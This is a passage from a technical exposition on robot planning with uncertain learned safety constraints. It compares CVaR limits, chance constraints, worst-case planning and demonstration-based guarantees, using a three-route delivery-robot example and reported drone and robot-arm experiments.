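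and risk falls as viability rises. The second factor is a prior from a language model, which rated about 60,000 pairs of household objects from unsafe to safe. The first comes from seven short videos of a person moving objects around one another, and is the share of safe handling that took place within distance $d$. If people always keep a knife well away from a hand, the viability stays low until the distance is large.

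Bayes' rule also requires dividing by the overall probability of each distance. Chen and colleagues point out that computing this would need unsafe examples, which they deliberately don't collect. They leave the term out, assuming that without a task or a concern for safety, the distance between two objects wouldn't depend on what the objects are. As a result, the numbers can be compared with each other but have no absolute meaning.

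Some decisions only require comparing risks. When the robot had to choose a shelf for a cup, the model ranked the shelf with a laptop as the riskiest, followed by the one with a keyboard, and picked a shelf with no electronics. Across two scenes, its choices of the least and most risky trajectories all matched those of 17 human participants. A yes-or-no constraint that forbade both the laptop and keyboard shelves would not have ranked one as riskier than the other.

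The larger test used 16 tasks with a real robot. Fourteen people rated how risky the resulting movements looked, giving 224 ratings for each method. The test compared the method with a diffusion policy and a vision-language-action model, two kinds of neural network that learn to control a robot from demonstrations, and used a person operating the robot by hand as a reference.

| Method | Best rating | Best or second-best rating |
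|---|---|---|
| risk field | 134 | 196 |
| diffusion policy | 14 | 29 |
| vision-language-action model | 13 | 31 |
| human operator | 62 | 191 |

Raters clearly preferred the risk field to the two learned policies, and gave it the top rating more than twice as often as they gave it to the human operator. However, the learned policies trained on only about 30 demonstrations, and the risk field worked with a conventional path planner that explicitly steers around obstacles. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of graded risk from that of the planner.

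To plan these movements, Chen and colleagues also turned the graded risk back into a hard constraint. They converted a viability threshold of 0.1 into a radius around each object and had the planner avoid everything within it. A trade-off would have required specifying how much extra path length a given reduction in risk justifies, and the viability scale can't determine that because its values have no absolute meaning. The threshold has a similar problem, since rescaling the viability would leave every comparison unchanged but move the edge of the forbidden region.

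## Risk levels over possible constraints

To make BROIL more cautious, an engineer can raise $\alpha$. The obvious way to carry this setting over to constraints is to replace the uncertain return with the uncertain cost and limit its CVaR. High costs are bad, so the CVaR of a cost averages its highest values, and the formula becomes a minimum:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X]=\min_{\sigma}\Big(\sigma+\tfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,X-\sigma)\big]\Big).$$

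The planner would require this to be at most $d$, and the engineer would choose $\alpha$. This approach works for a budgeted constraint, but for a hard constraint, every value of $\alpha$ allows the same plans.

### Why the risk level has no effect at a zero limit

Let $X_i=u^{\mathsf T}c_i\ge 0$ be a plan's expected cost under hypothesis $i$, which has probability $p_i>0$. For any $\alpha$ from 0 up to but not including 1,

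$$0\;\le\;\sum_i p_iX_i\;\le\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X]\;\le\;\max_i X_i ,$$

because the average of the worst part is at least the average of the whole and at most the worst value. If the maximum is zero, the mean and the CVaR are zero too. Conversely, suppose the mean is zero. It is a sum of terms that can't be negative, so every term $p_iX_i$ is zero, and since every $p_i$ is positive, every $X_i$ is zero. Requiring the mean, the CVaR or the maximum to be zero is therefore the same requirement. BROIL's weighted sum of mean and CVaR lies between the two, so $\lambda$ has no effect either.

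The proof depends on costs never being negative. A good return under one reward function can offset a bad return under another, but a nonnegative cost under one possible constraint can't offset the cost of violating another.

The worst $1-\alpha$ share of the posterior can't contain more cost than the whole posterior does, so $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X]\le\mathbb{E}[X]/(1-\alpha)$. Limiting the CVaR to $d$ is therefore at least as strict as limiting the mean to $d$, and at most as strict as limiting the mean to $(1-\alpha)d$. These two limits on the mean are equal when $d=0$, so changing $\alpha$ then has no effect.

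If the delivery robot became certain that the long route was allowed, a zero limit would make it take that route on every trip, whether $\alpha$ was 0, 0.5 or 0.99, because both other routes would still have a positive expected cost.

In BROIL, the estimated mean and CVaR of a plan converge as the number of posterior samples grows. With a zero limit, the plan must satisfy every sampled hypothesis, so more samples mean more prohibitions, and the sample count unintentionally determines how cautious the planner is. With 100 samples from the delivery robot's posterior, there is a 37% chance of never drawing the hypothesis that forbids the long route. With 1,000 samples, the chance is about 1 in 23,000, so the planner will almost certainly find that no route is left.

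BROIL's baseline-regret version compares the plan with the demonstrator. This doesn't help if the demonstrator obeys the constraint under every hypothesis in the posterior, because the planner then subtracts zero from every cost. If the posterior allows for mistakes by the demonstrator, some differences can be negative and $\alpha$ matters again. But the plan may then break the rule as often as the demonstrator would have, so the constraint is no longer hard.

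Unlike the other measures of caution, the VaR of a plan's cost at level $\alpha$ is zero whenever the plan has zero cost under hypotheses with a combined probability of at least $\alpha$, whatever its cost under the others. Requiring a VaR of zero is a chance constraint with $\varepsilon=1-\alpha$.

### What a positive limit restores

With $d>0$, the inequalities above give an ordered family of constraints. The limit on the mean is the loosest, the limit on the maximum is the strictest, and the CVaR moves from one to the other as $\alpha$ rises. Each member of the family is still a linear program. The planner maximises $r^{\mathsf T}u$ subject to the flow condition and

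$$\sigma+\tfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_iz_i\le d,\qquad z_i\ge c_i^{\mathsf T}u-\sigma,\qquad z_i\ge 0 .$$

These are the shortfall variables from BROIL with the signs reversed, and they have moved from the objective into a constraint.

In the three-route example with $d=0.05$, the setting works much as it does for rewards:

| $\alpha$ | Best plan | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | short on one trip in six, otherwise medium | 8.33 |
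| 0.2 | always medium | 8 |
| 0.5 | medium and long equally often | 6 |
| 0.8 | always long | 4 |

No plan meets the limit when $\alpha$ is above 0.8. For $\alpha$ up to 0.85, the worst $1-\alpha$ share of the posterior includes all three prohibitions, so the CVaR is the mean divided by $1-\alpha$. Moving down the table therefore has the same effect as lowering the limit on the mean from 0.05 to 0.01.

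A limit like this caps the average rate at which the robot breaks a rule, but it doesn't make the robot likely to obey the true rule on every trip. The plan in the first row breaks a rule on 5% of trips on average, but over many trips it will almost certainly break one if either the short or the medium route is forbidden, which has probability 0.14. A limit on the mean also allows a cost of up to $d/p_i$ under hypothesis $i$. For the long route this is $0.05/0.01=5$, but the highest possible cost is only 1, so the limit allows the robot to take that route on every trip.

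An engineer without reliable probabilities can describe the uncertainty as a set instead. *Trading Safety Versus Performance* (2015), on deploying robotic swarms, adds an unknown error to each known cost and plans for the worst errors in a set. The set restricts each error to an interval and limits their combined deviation. An engineer can raise the second limit to make the planner more cautious, but this too has no effect when the allowed cost is zero, because the plan then can't use any action that some error in the set could make even slightly costly.

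### Violations as yes-or-no events

For a hard constraint, the important quantity is the posterior probability $p$ that the plan breaks the true rule. Let $Y$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If $p\ge 1-\alpha$, the worst $1-\alpha$ share of the posterior consists entirely of violations, and the CVaR is 1. Otherwise violations fill a fraction $p/(1-\alpha)$ of that share and the rest contributes zero. Therefore

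$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Y]=\min\Big(1,\;\frac{p}{1-\alpha}\Big).$$

The general formula agrees. For a yes-or-no event, its minimum is always at $\sigma=0$, which gives $p/(1-\alpha)$, or at $\sigma=1$, which gives 1.

Limiting this CVaR to some $\kappa$ below 1 gives the requirement $p\le\kappa(1-\alpha)$, which is a chance constraint with $\varepsilon=\kappa(1-\alpha)$. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ and $\kappa=0.1$ gives $\varepsilon=0.05$, and so does setting $\alpha=0.9$ and $\kappa=0.5$. The engineer chooses both $\alpha$ and $\kappa$, but only the product $\kappa(1-\alpha)$ affects which plans are allowed. With $\kappa=0$, the plan must again satisfy every hypothesis.

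A planner could instead look for the plan with the lowest CVaR. For the three routes, the values are:

| $\alpha$ | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Raising $\alpha$ can make two routes tie, but it never reverses their order. At $\alpha = 0.99$, the planner can no longer distinguish a 1% risk from a 10% risk.

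The same formula shows why $\alpha$ is useful in the reward version. If the robot always takes one route, its return is the route's normal return minus $20Y$, so the CVaR of the return is the normal return minus $20\min(1,p/(1-\alpha))$. At $\alpha=0.90$, this gives −10, 0 and 2 for the three routes, matching BROIL's calculation. Raising $\alpha$ gives a possible loss more weight relative to a known return, so the best route changes. A hard constraint doesn't specify how much return a violation is worth, so $\alpha$ has no such weight to increase.

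### Choosing which hypotheses to satisfy

A chance constraint does provide an adjustable level of caution for hard constraints. In the three-route example, it allows more as $\varepsilon$ rises:

| $\varepsilon$ | Allowed plans | Best return |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.01 | none | – |
| 0.01 | always long | 4 |
| 0.04 | always medium, or always long | 8 |
| 0.05 | medium, long, or any mix of the two | 8 |
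| 0.10 | as at 0.05, or always short | 10 |

The row for 0.04 shows why it is hard to optimise under such constraints. Always taking the medium route breaks the rule with probability 0.04, and always taking the long route does so with probability 0.01. A plan that mixes them breaks the rule if either route is forbidden, which has probability 0.05. The allowed set is therefore two separate points without the line between them, so it is not convex. A planner that starts at the long route and improves its plan in small steps can't reach the medium route, because every step in that direction leaves the allowed set. The set becomes convex at $\varepsilon=0.05$ and stops being convex at 0.10.

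Behind the geometry is a choice of which hypotheses the plan will satisfy. Once the planner has chosen, the rest is a linear program, but there can be very many choices. With 100 equally likely hypotheses and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the plan may break any five, which can be selected in about 75 million ways. The standard formulation gives each hypothesis a yes-or-no variable $b_i$, which is 1 if the plan is allowed to break it:

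$$u^{\mathsf T}c_i\le K\,b_i,\qquad \sum_i p_ib_i\le\varepsilon,\qquad b_i\in\{0,1\},$$

where $K$ is the highest cost that any plan could have. Software for such mixed-integer programs usually begins by letting the $b_i$ be fractions. The smallest fraction that works is $b_i=u^{\mathsf T}c_i/K$, and the second condition then becomes $\sum_i p_i\,u^{\mathsf T}c_i\le\varepsilon K$, which is a limit on the mean cost. In the three-route example with $\varepsilon=0.05$, this easier problem has the solution from the first row of the previous section's budget table, the plan that takes the short route on one trip in six. That plan breaks the rule with probability 0.14, so the software still has to search for a plan that meets the real requirement.

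The search is hard in general. Lejeune (2010), in *Pattern Method for Probabilistic Programming Problems*, notes that chance constraints with discretely distributed quantities lead to non-convex, NP-hard problems. Xie and Ahmed (2018) prove that no method can guarantee a solution within a constant factor of the best one for every chance-constrained problem. They do give a guarantee for covering problems, where scaling up an acceptable solution keeps it acceptable, if the solution may exceed the permitted probability of violation by a limited amount. A limit on cost lacks this scaling property, because scaling up a solution uses more of the allowance.

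A problem that is hard in general can still be solvable in particular cases. *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (Küçükyavuz and Jiang, 2021) reviews a large literature on better mixed-integer formulations for finite lists of scenarios. Luedtke developed an exact method for such lists that can also solve efficiently for a series of risk levels. A posterior made of samples is one such list, and checking a given plan against it is easy because the planner only has to add up the probabilities of the hypotheses under which the plan violates a constraint.

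Chou and colleagues must handle infinitely many hypotheses, so their planner chooses a trajectory together with a set of boxes in the space of constraint parameters. The trajectory must be safe for every parameter value in the boxes, and the boxes must contain at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the posterior probability. Chou and colleagues prove that any trajectory found this way satisfies the chance constraint. It may not be the best one, because the hypotheses under which the best trajectory is safe might not form a union of a few boxes. The calculation requires a prior that is easy to integrate over boxes, and the main experiments use a uniform one.

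A simpler approach avoids the choice by drawing samples from the posterior and satisfying all of them. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, quote a result by Calafiore and Campi on how many samples this needs. For a convex problem with $n$ variables, the solution satisfies the chance constraint with probability at least $1-\delta$, under mild conditions, if the number of samples is at least

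$$\frac{2n}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{12}{\varepsilon}+\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}+2n .$$

With $n=200$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$, the formula requires 285,063 samples. An occupancy measure has one variable for each state-action pair, so 200 variables cover only a 50-cell grid with four actions per cell. With hard constraints, a sample this large would also include most of the improbable prohibitions, and there may be no plan that obeys them all.

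Chou and colleagues compared their planner with a variant of this approach on a simulated four-rotor drone carrying a payload of uncertain weight past an uncertain obstacle. After one demonstration, seven parameters remained to be learned, six for the obstacle and one for the permitted control effort. No trajectory could reach the goal in the allotted time and satisfy every remaining hypothesis. Their planner's trajectory passed over every possible position of the obstacle, though it might require too much control effort. The variant drew hypotheses and enforced them until no feasible plan remained.

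| Planner | Violations (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| chooses which hypotheses to satisfy | 0.54 ± 0.94 |
| enforces random samples | 1.30 ± 1.36 |
| avoids only what is certainly forbidden | 9.10 ± 4.65 |

The result supports choosing hypotheses deliberately, since random sampling may use up the available freedom on hypotheses that are hard to satisfy. But the test drew the true constraints from the same uniform distribution that the planner assumed, so it doesn't show how the planner would perform with a wrong posterior. The numbers also include the benefit of replanning after a violation.

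### When a convex substitute works

Maximising VaR can be hard for rewards too. *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) finds that, for uncertain rewards and transitions, some forms of the problem can be solved efficiently and others are "highly intractable". BROIL's substitute, CVaR, still gives a valid guarantee because the CVaR of returns is never above their VaR. If a plan has a CVaR of 2 at level 0.90, its return is at least 2 with posterior probability at least 0.90.

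Optimizing CVaR instead of VaR still gives the planner a plan, but its VaR can be much lower than the best achievable. In the reward version of the three-route example at $\alpha=0.90$, the short route has the best VaR, 10, but the best CVaR plan takes the long route, which has a VaR of 4.

For constraints, Nemirovski and Shapiro construct the corresponding substitute. Write $F=u^{\mathsf T}c-d$ for the amount by which a plan exceeds the limit. The probability of a violation is the expected value of a step function that is 1 when $F>0$ and 0 otherwise. The step is not convex, so they put a convex function above it. For any $t>0$,

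$$\Pr(F>0)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1+F/t)\big].$$

If the right-hand side is at most $\varepsilon$, the chance constraint holds. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that this ramp gives the tightest bound of its kind, and that choosing the best $t$ is equivalent to requiring $\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}[F]\le 0$. *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints* (Nemirovski, 2012) adds that this CVaR is easy to compute when the distribution has a moderate number of possible outcomes, which suits a sampled posterior.

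The ramp works only when the plan has slack. A hypothesis contributes zero to the expectation if the plan satisfies it with slack of at least $t$. If the plan satisfies it with no slack, then $F=0$ and the hypothesis contributes 1, the same as a violation in the original step function. With a hard constraint, no plan has slack, so the best choice of $t$ reduces the requirement to a mean cost of zero, which is the zero-limit result again.

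The three-route example shows the substitute getting worse as the limit shrinks. Suppose the rule allows the suspect route on a share $d$ of trips, and $\varepsilon=0.04$:

| Limit $d$ | Best return, chance constraint | Best return, CVaR at $\alpha=0.96$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 8.8 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 8.6 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 8.4 | no plan |
| 0 | 8 | no plan |

At $d=0.5$, an even split between the short and medium routes satisfies the constraint under every hypothesis, so nothing is lost. As the limit falls, the chance constraint lets the robot ignore the 4% probability that the medium route is suspect, but the CVaR still counts how badly the plan would do in that case.

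Jiang and Chen (2026) say that plain CVaR can give "overly conservative" solutions, so they multiply the constraint for each scenario by its own factor before taking the CVaR. A positive factor doesn't change whether a plan satisfies the constraint in a given scenario, but it changes how heavily a violation counts, and well-chosen factors make the approximation tighter. This can help with budgets. For a hard constraint, it doesn't change which plans have a CVaR of zero, because a positive multiple of a positive cost is still positive. A factor of zero would drop the hypothesis altogether, but the planner would then again have to choose which hypotheses to satisfy.

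The case that most often escapes these problems is a Gaussian distribution. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) describes Delage and Mannor's version for rewards. If the reward vector is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the return of a plan is Gaussian too, and its VaR is

$$u^{\mathsf T}\mu-\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\sqrt{u^{\mathsf T}\Sigma u},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution. For $\alpha$ above one half, maximising this is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that commercial software solves efficiently. *Exact and Approximate Convex Reformulation of Linear Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses the same kind of formula to keep a system with Gaussian noise within linear limits.

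For a budgeted constraint with a Gaussian cost, the condition is $u^{\mathsf T}\mu+\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)\sqrt{u^{\mathsf T}\Sigma u}\le d$. When the budget $d$ is zero, mean costs are non-negative and $\varepsilon$ is below one half, both terms on the left must be zero, so $\varepsilon$ has no effect. A Gaussian also describes a prohibition poorly, because it gives some probability to negative costs and can't represent a route that is either allowed or forbidden.

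*Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (Nguyen, Lisser and Singh, 2022) relaxes the assumption that the distribution is known exactly, requiring the chance constraint to hold for every distribution in a set. It assumes the transitions are known. When rewards can take any value, several such sets again give second-order cone programs. Sets based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, bring back yes-or-no variables. The paper treats nonnegative vectors, such as costs, separately.

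### Randomising

The equal mix hedges against uncertain rewards but not against hard constraints. It has a 15% chance of breaking the rule, compared with 1% for the long route. Adding a route to the mix can increase the number of possible constraints the plan violates, but never reduce it.

In general, a planner facing hard constraints and a known reward never needs to randomise. The best plan under a chance constraint satisfies some set of hypotheses. For each hypothesis in this set, the condition $u^{\mathsf T}c_i=0$ requires certain entries of $u$ to be zero. Since the entries of $u$ are non-negative, setting these to zero picks out a face of the set of occupancy measures, just as $u_S=0$ picks out one edge of the triangle of possible mixes. The corners of a face are also corners of the whole set, so they correspond to deterministic policies. The return is linear, so it reaches its maximum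 on the face at a corner. Some deterministic policy therefore satisfies the same hypotheses with at least as high a return.

With uncertain rewards, by contrast, ruling out randomisation can make planning much harder. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) study a model in which only a limited number of states can depart from their expected parameters. Mannor, Mebel and Xu had shown how to compute the best randomised policy efficiently when only the rewards are uncertain. Wu and colleagues prove that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, even if only one reward at the end of the process can change.

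The chance constraint here applies to the policy the robot follows after any coin toss that selects its route. If the probability in the constraint included the toss, the set of allowed mixtures would be convex, and the robot could toss a coin once, before its first trip, to commit to either the medium or the long route. The overall probability of violation would be only 0.025, which is below $\varepsilon=0.04$. But at $\varepsilon=0.05$, this interpretation would also allow a toss that selects the short route one time in six and the medium route otherwise. Whenever the short route came up, the robot would set out on a plan with a 10% chance of breaking the rule, which would be unacceptable to someone who wanted every plan the robot carries out to be at least 95% likely to be permissible.

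Memory doesn't help with a posterior chance constraint either, as long as the agent learns nothing about the constraint while acting. Costs and returns depend only on the occupancy measure, and a policy that uses only the current state can produce any occupancy measure that a policy with memory can. Memory can help with chance constraints on the outcome of a run. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) limits the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a budget, and lets the policy depend on information about the trajectory so far. An agent that has used most of its budget may need to act more carefully than one in the same state that has used none.

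### Per-step and whole-plan adversaries

With uncertain rewards, IRD's per-step planner was more pessimistic than the trajectory-wide one, as the path over gravel and mud showed. For hard constraints on states, the two planners allow exactly the same trajectories:

$$\max_i\sum_t c_i(s_t)=0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\sum_t\max_i c_i(s_t)=0 .$$

Both planners require that no state on the trajectory be forbidden under any hypothesis. Suppose either gravel or mud is forbidden, but the planners don't know which. Both reject a path that crosses gravel and mud, because it breaks the rule in either case. They also reject a path that crosses only one.

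This makes worst-case planning simpler for hard constraints than for rewards. The planner can merge its hypotheses into one map, marking a state as forbidden if it is forbidden under any hypothesis, and solve an ordinary MDP on the remaining states. Rectangularity made the delivery robot's cautious plan for uncertain rewards much worse, but it does no harm here. The whole-plan version also needs only one pessimistic sample for each type of terrain, which is the advantage Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw in the per-step version.

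The two planners again give different results under a budget. If crossing the forbidden terrain costs 1 and the limit is 1, the path over gravel and mud costs 1 under either hypothesis, so it passes the whole-plan test. The per-step planner adds the worst cases for gravel and mud, gets 2, and rejects the path.

Chance constraints also depend on which states are forbidden together. Suppose a path crosses ten cells, each of which has a 2% chance of being forbidden:

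| How the prohibitions are related | Probability that the path breaks the rule |
|---|---|
| all ten cells are forbidden together or not at all | 0.02 |
| each cell is independent of the others | 0.18 |
| at most one cell is forbidden | 0.20 |

With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the path is acceptable only in the first case, whereas worst-case planning rejects it in all three.

A planner can ignore these relationships by giving each rule its own chance constraint. *Distributionally robust chance constrained Markov decision process with Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2023) distinguishes this individual form from the joint form, which requires all the rules to hold together with a given probability. The individual form is easy for hard constraints because it forbids any state whose own probability of being forbidden is above $\varepsilon$. In the three-route example at $\varepsilon=0.04$, it forbids the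 short route and allows any mix of the other two. But such a mix breaks the true rule with probability 0.05, and on a path through many states that each have a small probability of being forbidden, the total probability of breaking the rule can be far higher than $\varepsilon$.

Nemirovski describes a safe correction, which divides $\varepsilon$ among the individual constraints so that their permitted probabilities sum to at most $\varepsilon$. An equal division gives each of the three routes about 0.013, which leaves only the long one, with a return of 4 instead of 8. The division is stricter than necessary when prohibitions overlap. It would allow each of the ten cells that are forbidden together only 0.005, and so reject a path whose actual risk is 0.02.

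Two planners that Chou and colleagues use for more complicated constraints differ in the same way. Minimum Constraint Removal samples a finite set of possible constraints and looks for a path that violates as few of them as possible. A sampled obstacle that blocks several parts of the path counts only once. The Blindfolded Traveler's Problem planner estimates a separate probability of safety for each link in a network of possible movements and adds up a score link by link. Two risky links contribute the same amount to this score whether they could be blocked by the same obstacle or by different ones.

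## When no plan satisfies every possible constraint

Worst-case planning over rewards may produce a poor plan, but in a finite problem it always produces one, because reward functions affect how policies score without ruling any out. A possible constraint does remove policies. Let $\mathcal U$ be the set of occupancy measures that policies can produce. If hypothesis $i$ is a hard constraint, it leaves only

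$$\mathcal U_i=\{u\in\mathcal U:\;u^{\mathsf T}c_i=0\},$$

and a worst-case plan has to lie in all of these sets at once. Each set may contain good plans even though no plan is in all of them.

In the three-route example, $\mathcal U$ is a triangle with one route at each corner, and forbidding a route leaves only the opposite edge. Any two edges meet at a corner, so always taking the long route, for instance, is allowed whether the short or the medium route is forbidden. But the three edges have no point in common, so the worst-case problem is infeasible, even though 85% of the posterior forbids nothing and a robot that knew the true hypothesis could always earn at least 8. The problem would be feasible without the hypothesis that forbids the long route, which has a probability of 1%.

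Budgets can conflict in the same way. If each hypothesis allows its suspect route on at most a share $d$ of trips, a plan that satisfies all three must keep every route's share at or below $d$. The three shares add up to 1, so such a plan exists only if $d$ is at least one third. At exactly one third, the only such plan is the equal mix, which also had the best worst-case reward.

If an action is certainly allowed, the problem can't become infeasible. A robot that is allowed to cancel deliveries always has a plan, although the plan may be to cancel every delivery. Too much caution can therefore appear as an error message or as a robot that never leaves the depot, depending partly on whether the engineer included doing nothing among the actions. Sometimes doing nothing isn't allowed, as when a car is in the middle of a motorway.

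### More samples, fewer plans

The number of posterior samples can decide whether a plan exists. Suppose the delivery robot draws $N$ hypotheses and takes the best route that none of them forbids. It has no plan if all three prohibitions have turned up, which has probability

$$1-0.90^N-0.96^N-0.99^N+0.86^N+0.89^N+0.95^N-0.85^N .$$

Each of the first three powers is the chance that one particular prohibition is missing from the sample. The remaining terms correct for samples in which two or three are missing.

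| Samples | Takes short | Takes medium | Takes long | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 34% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 12% | 39% | 40% | 8% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 2% | 36% | 62% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Although the posterior is the same in every row, with 5 samples the robot usually takes the route most likely to be forbidden, and with 500 it almost never has a plan.

In the reward version, the same samples lead the planner to the correct plan. Once the sample includes all three bad-route reward functions, the worst-case plan is the equal mix, with the correct guarantee of 0.67, and further samples don't change it. With 100 samples, the reward planner has a 62% chance of having reached this plan, and in exactly those cases the constraint planner has no route left. Estimates of mean return also improve with more samples. For the short route, the standard error is 1.3 with 20 samples,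 0.6 with 100 and 0.27 with 500. Brown and colleagues point out that for a continuous posterior their program is a sample average approximation, a common method in stochastic programming whose behaviour with finite samples is well understood.

### Copying the demonstrator

Under a zero-one likelihood, demonstrated behaviour satisfies every constraint hypothesis left in the posterior. The worst-case problem is therefore feasible in the demonstrator's original setting, and its solution has a return at least as high as the demonstrator's. The delivery robot's posterior leaves all three routes in doubt, so its evidence must come from other trips, and it has no demonstrated plan to copy. If it now saw one person take the medium route, it would have a worst-case plan with a return of 8.

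BROIL's baseline-regret version can promise only to do no worse than the demonstrator, whereas here the plan also obeys the rule. (If actions have uncertain outcomes, this requires knowing the demonstrator's policy. A few permitted runs may just have been lucky.)

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, extend the guarantee to combinations of demonstrations. Their demonstrators may want different things, and the learner doesn't know what, but all of them obey the same limits on expected cost. Costs are linear in some features, such as speed or distance from other cars. Let $f(\pi)$ be the expected discounted features of policy $\pi$. If $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ are the demonstrators' policies, then every policy in the set

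$$\mathcal S=\Big\{\pi:\;f(\pi)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_jf(\pi_j),\;\;w_j\ge 0,\;\;\sum_j w_j=1\Big\}$$

is safe, because its expected costs are weighted averages of costs that were all within the limits.

Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set is certain to be safe without further assumptions. For any policy outside $\mathcal S$, there are rewards and constraints under which every demonstrator behaved optimally but that policy violates a constraint. A learner that starts with no restrictions on the constraint can therefore be sure of safety only for mixtures of the behavior it has seen. If one person takes the short route and another takes the medium route, the robot is allowed to take either or mix them, but not to take the long one.

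Mixing demonstrations often gains nothing, because if the robot's reward is linear in the same features, the best policy in $\mathcal S$ does no better than the best single demonstration. In Lindner and colleagues' grid worlds, their method performed exactly as well as picking the best demonstrated policy, as long as the environment didn't change. A plan is guaranteed to exist, but its quality depends on how varied the demonstrations are. In a driving simulation, the method needed about 200 demonstrations to achieve high returns. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses demonstrations of several tasks under one shared constraint to reduce the tendency to forbid everything the expert did not do.

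Assumptions about the shape of the constraint can make it possible to certify that behaviour is safe even if nobody demonstrated it. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, call a state guaranteed safe if it is safe under every hypothesis that fits the data. Their program checks this by searching for a hypothesis that fits the data but makes the state unsafe.

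For example, suppose an obstacle in a corridor covers a single interval that includes the 5-metre mark but not the 3-metre mark. Everything below 3 metres must then be clear, even if nobody has been there. If there could be a second obstacle, only the 3-metre mark is certain to be clear. Chou and colleagues find the same trade-off with boxes. Allowing for too many boxes keeps the guarantee valid but may leave a very small safe set, while allowing for too few can make the guarantee false. Demonstrations can't establish a maximum number of boxes, because there may be obstacles that no demonstration went near.

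### New starts, goals and deadlines

When the robot can no longer copy the demonstrator, it loses its fallback and may have no plan that satisfies every possible constraint. Suppose the robot has seen someone take the medium route, and roadworks then close it. The short and long routes might each be forbidden, so no plan satisfies every hypothesis. A deadline can have the same effect. If the person took the long route but the next parcel is due too soon for the robot to do the same, only the short and medium routes are left, and either might be forbidden. A new reward can't cause this by itself, because the demonstrated trip is still possible and permitted, even if it now earns little.

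In their 2020 paper, which introduced the zero-one likelihood used here, Chou, Ozay and Berenson write that satisfying all possible constraints is "impossible in most realistic scenarios". For instance, a robot arm's plan in a cluttered home would be guaranteed safe only if the demonstrations had revealed every relevant obstacle. The guaranteed-safe region may also be in separate pieces, with the start in one and the goal in another.

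The planner therefore doesn't require a fixed probability of safety. One version looks for the plan that is least likely to break the true constraint. For the delivery robot, this is the long route, which has a 0.01 probability of breaking it. Such a plan exists whenever the robot has a way to reach its goal. If the robot runs into a constraint on the way, it updates its posterior and replans, often using contingency plans computed in advance.

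The other version minimises the plan's cost divided by its probability of being safe. If attempts were independent and each cost the same, this ratio would be the average total cost of trying until one succeeded. The ratio makes sense only if the cost has a natural zero. Suppose the three routes cost 2, 4 and 8, which preserves the differences between their returns. The short route has the lowest ratio. Adding 100 to every cost makes the medium route best, and adding 1,000 makes the long route best. Chou and colleagues used the ratio for joint movement and control effort, which have natural zeros.

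### The drone experiments

The earlier experiment with a drone carrying a payload of uncertain weight is an example of such a collapse. The single demonstration showed that a squared control effort of up to 97.85 was allowed, and left the true limit somewhere between 97.85 and 100. The new flight started lower and had only 30 time steps, too few to clear every possible obstacle without possibly exceeding the effort limit.

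The planner that chooses which hypotheses to satisfy averaged 0.54 violations per flight, compared with 1.30 for the planner that enforces random samples. The sampling planner used the last plan it had found when its samples became impossible to satisfy together. If the delivery robot did this, it would end up on whichever route's prohibition it drew last. It would take the long route 78% of the time, the medium route 18% and the short route 4%, for an average violation probability of 1.9%. Choosing the safest route would give 1%.

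The first plan satisfied only 69.10% of the possible constraints, so even the safest plan the planner could find had a 31% chance of a violation. With a chance constraint of $\varepsilon=0.05$, this planner would also have found no plan. The average of 0.54 is a sensible measure only if the drone can recover from each violation and continue. If the first violation destroyed the drone, the 31% chance would matter far more.

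The plans made after successive violations covered 54.90%, 56.33%, 73.91% and finally 98.00% of the constraints that were still possible. Multiplying these figures out gives an expected 0.53 violations, close to the measured average. Chou and colleagues also found that the predicted distribution closely matched 500,000 simulated trials. The match is good evidence that the planner calculates its probabilities correctly, but not that the posterior is right.

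The second experiment put a drone in a maze with a laser scanner that had a range of two metres. Some of the obstacles were known in advance. Five demonstrations had revealed five more but little about their size, which left 30 unknown parameters. The objective was to minimise the total squared control effort.

| Planner | Cost (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| minimises cost relative to probability of safety | 1.28 ± 0.27 |
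| stays in the guaranteed-safe region | 6.29 |
| optimistic about unseen space | 5.51 ± 1.65 |

In the maze, a plan that satisfied every hypothesis did exist, but its cost was almost five times as high. The optimistic planner explored a likely dead end and had to turn back.

The best planner in the table achieved its low cost without accepting collisions. Chou and colleagues required it to be able to see any doubtful state before reaching it, and to have a braking manoeuvre that was safe under every hypothesis. The drone could therefore fly towards a gap that might be blocked, look, and change course if necessary. A fixed plan has to be safe under every hypothesis, but a robot that can see a constraint before breaking it only needs some safe way to continue under each hypothesis. If the delivery robot could read a sign at the start of each route and then turn back, it could always obey the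 rule, since at most one route is forbidden.

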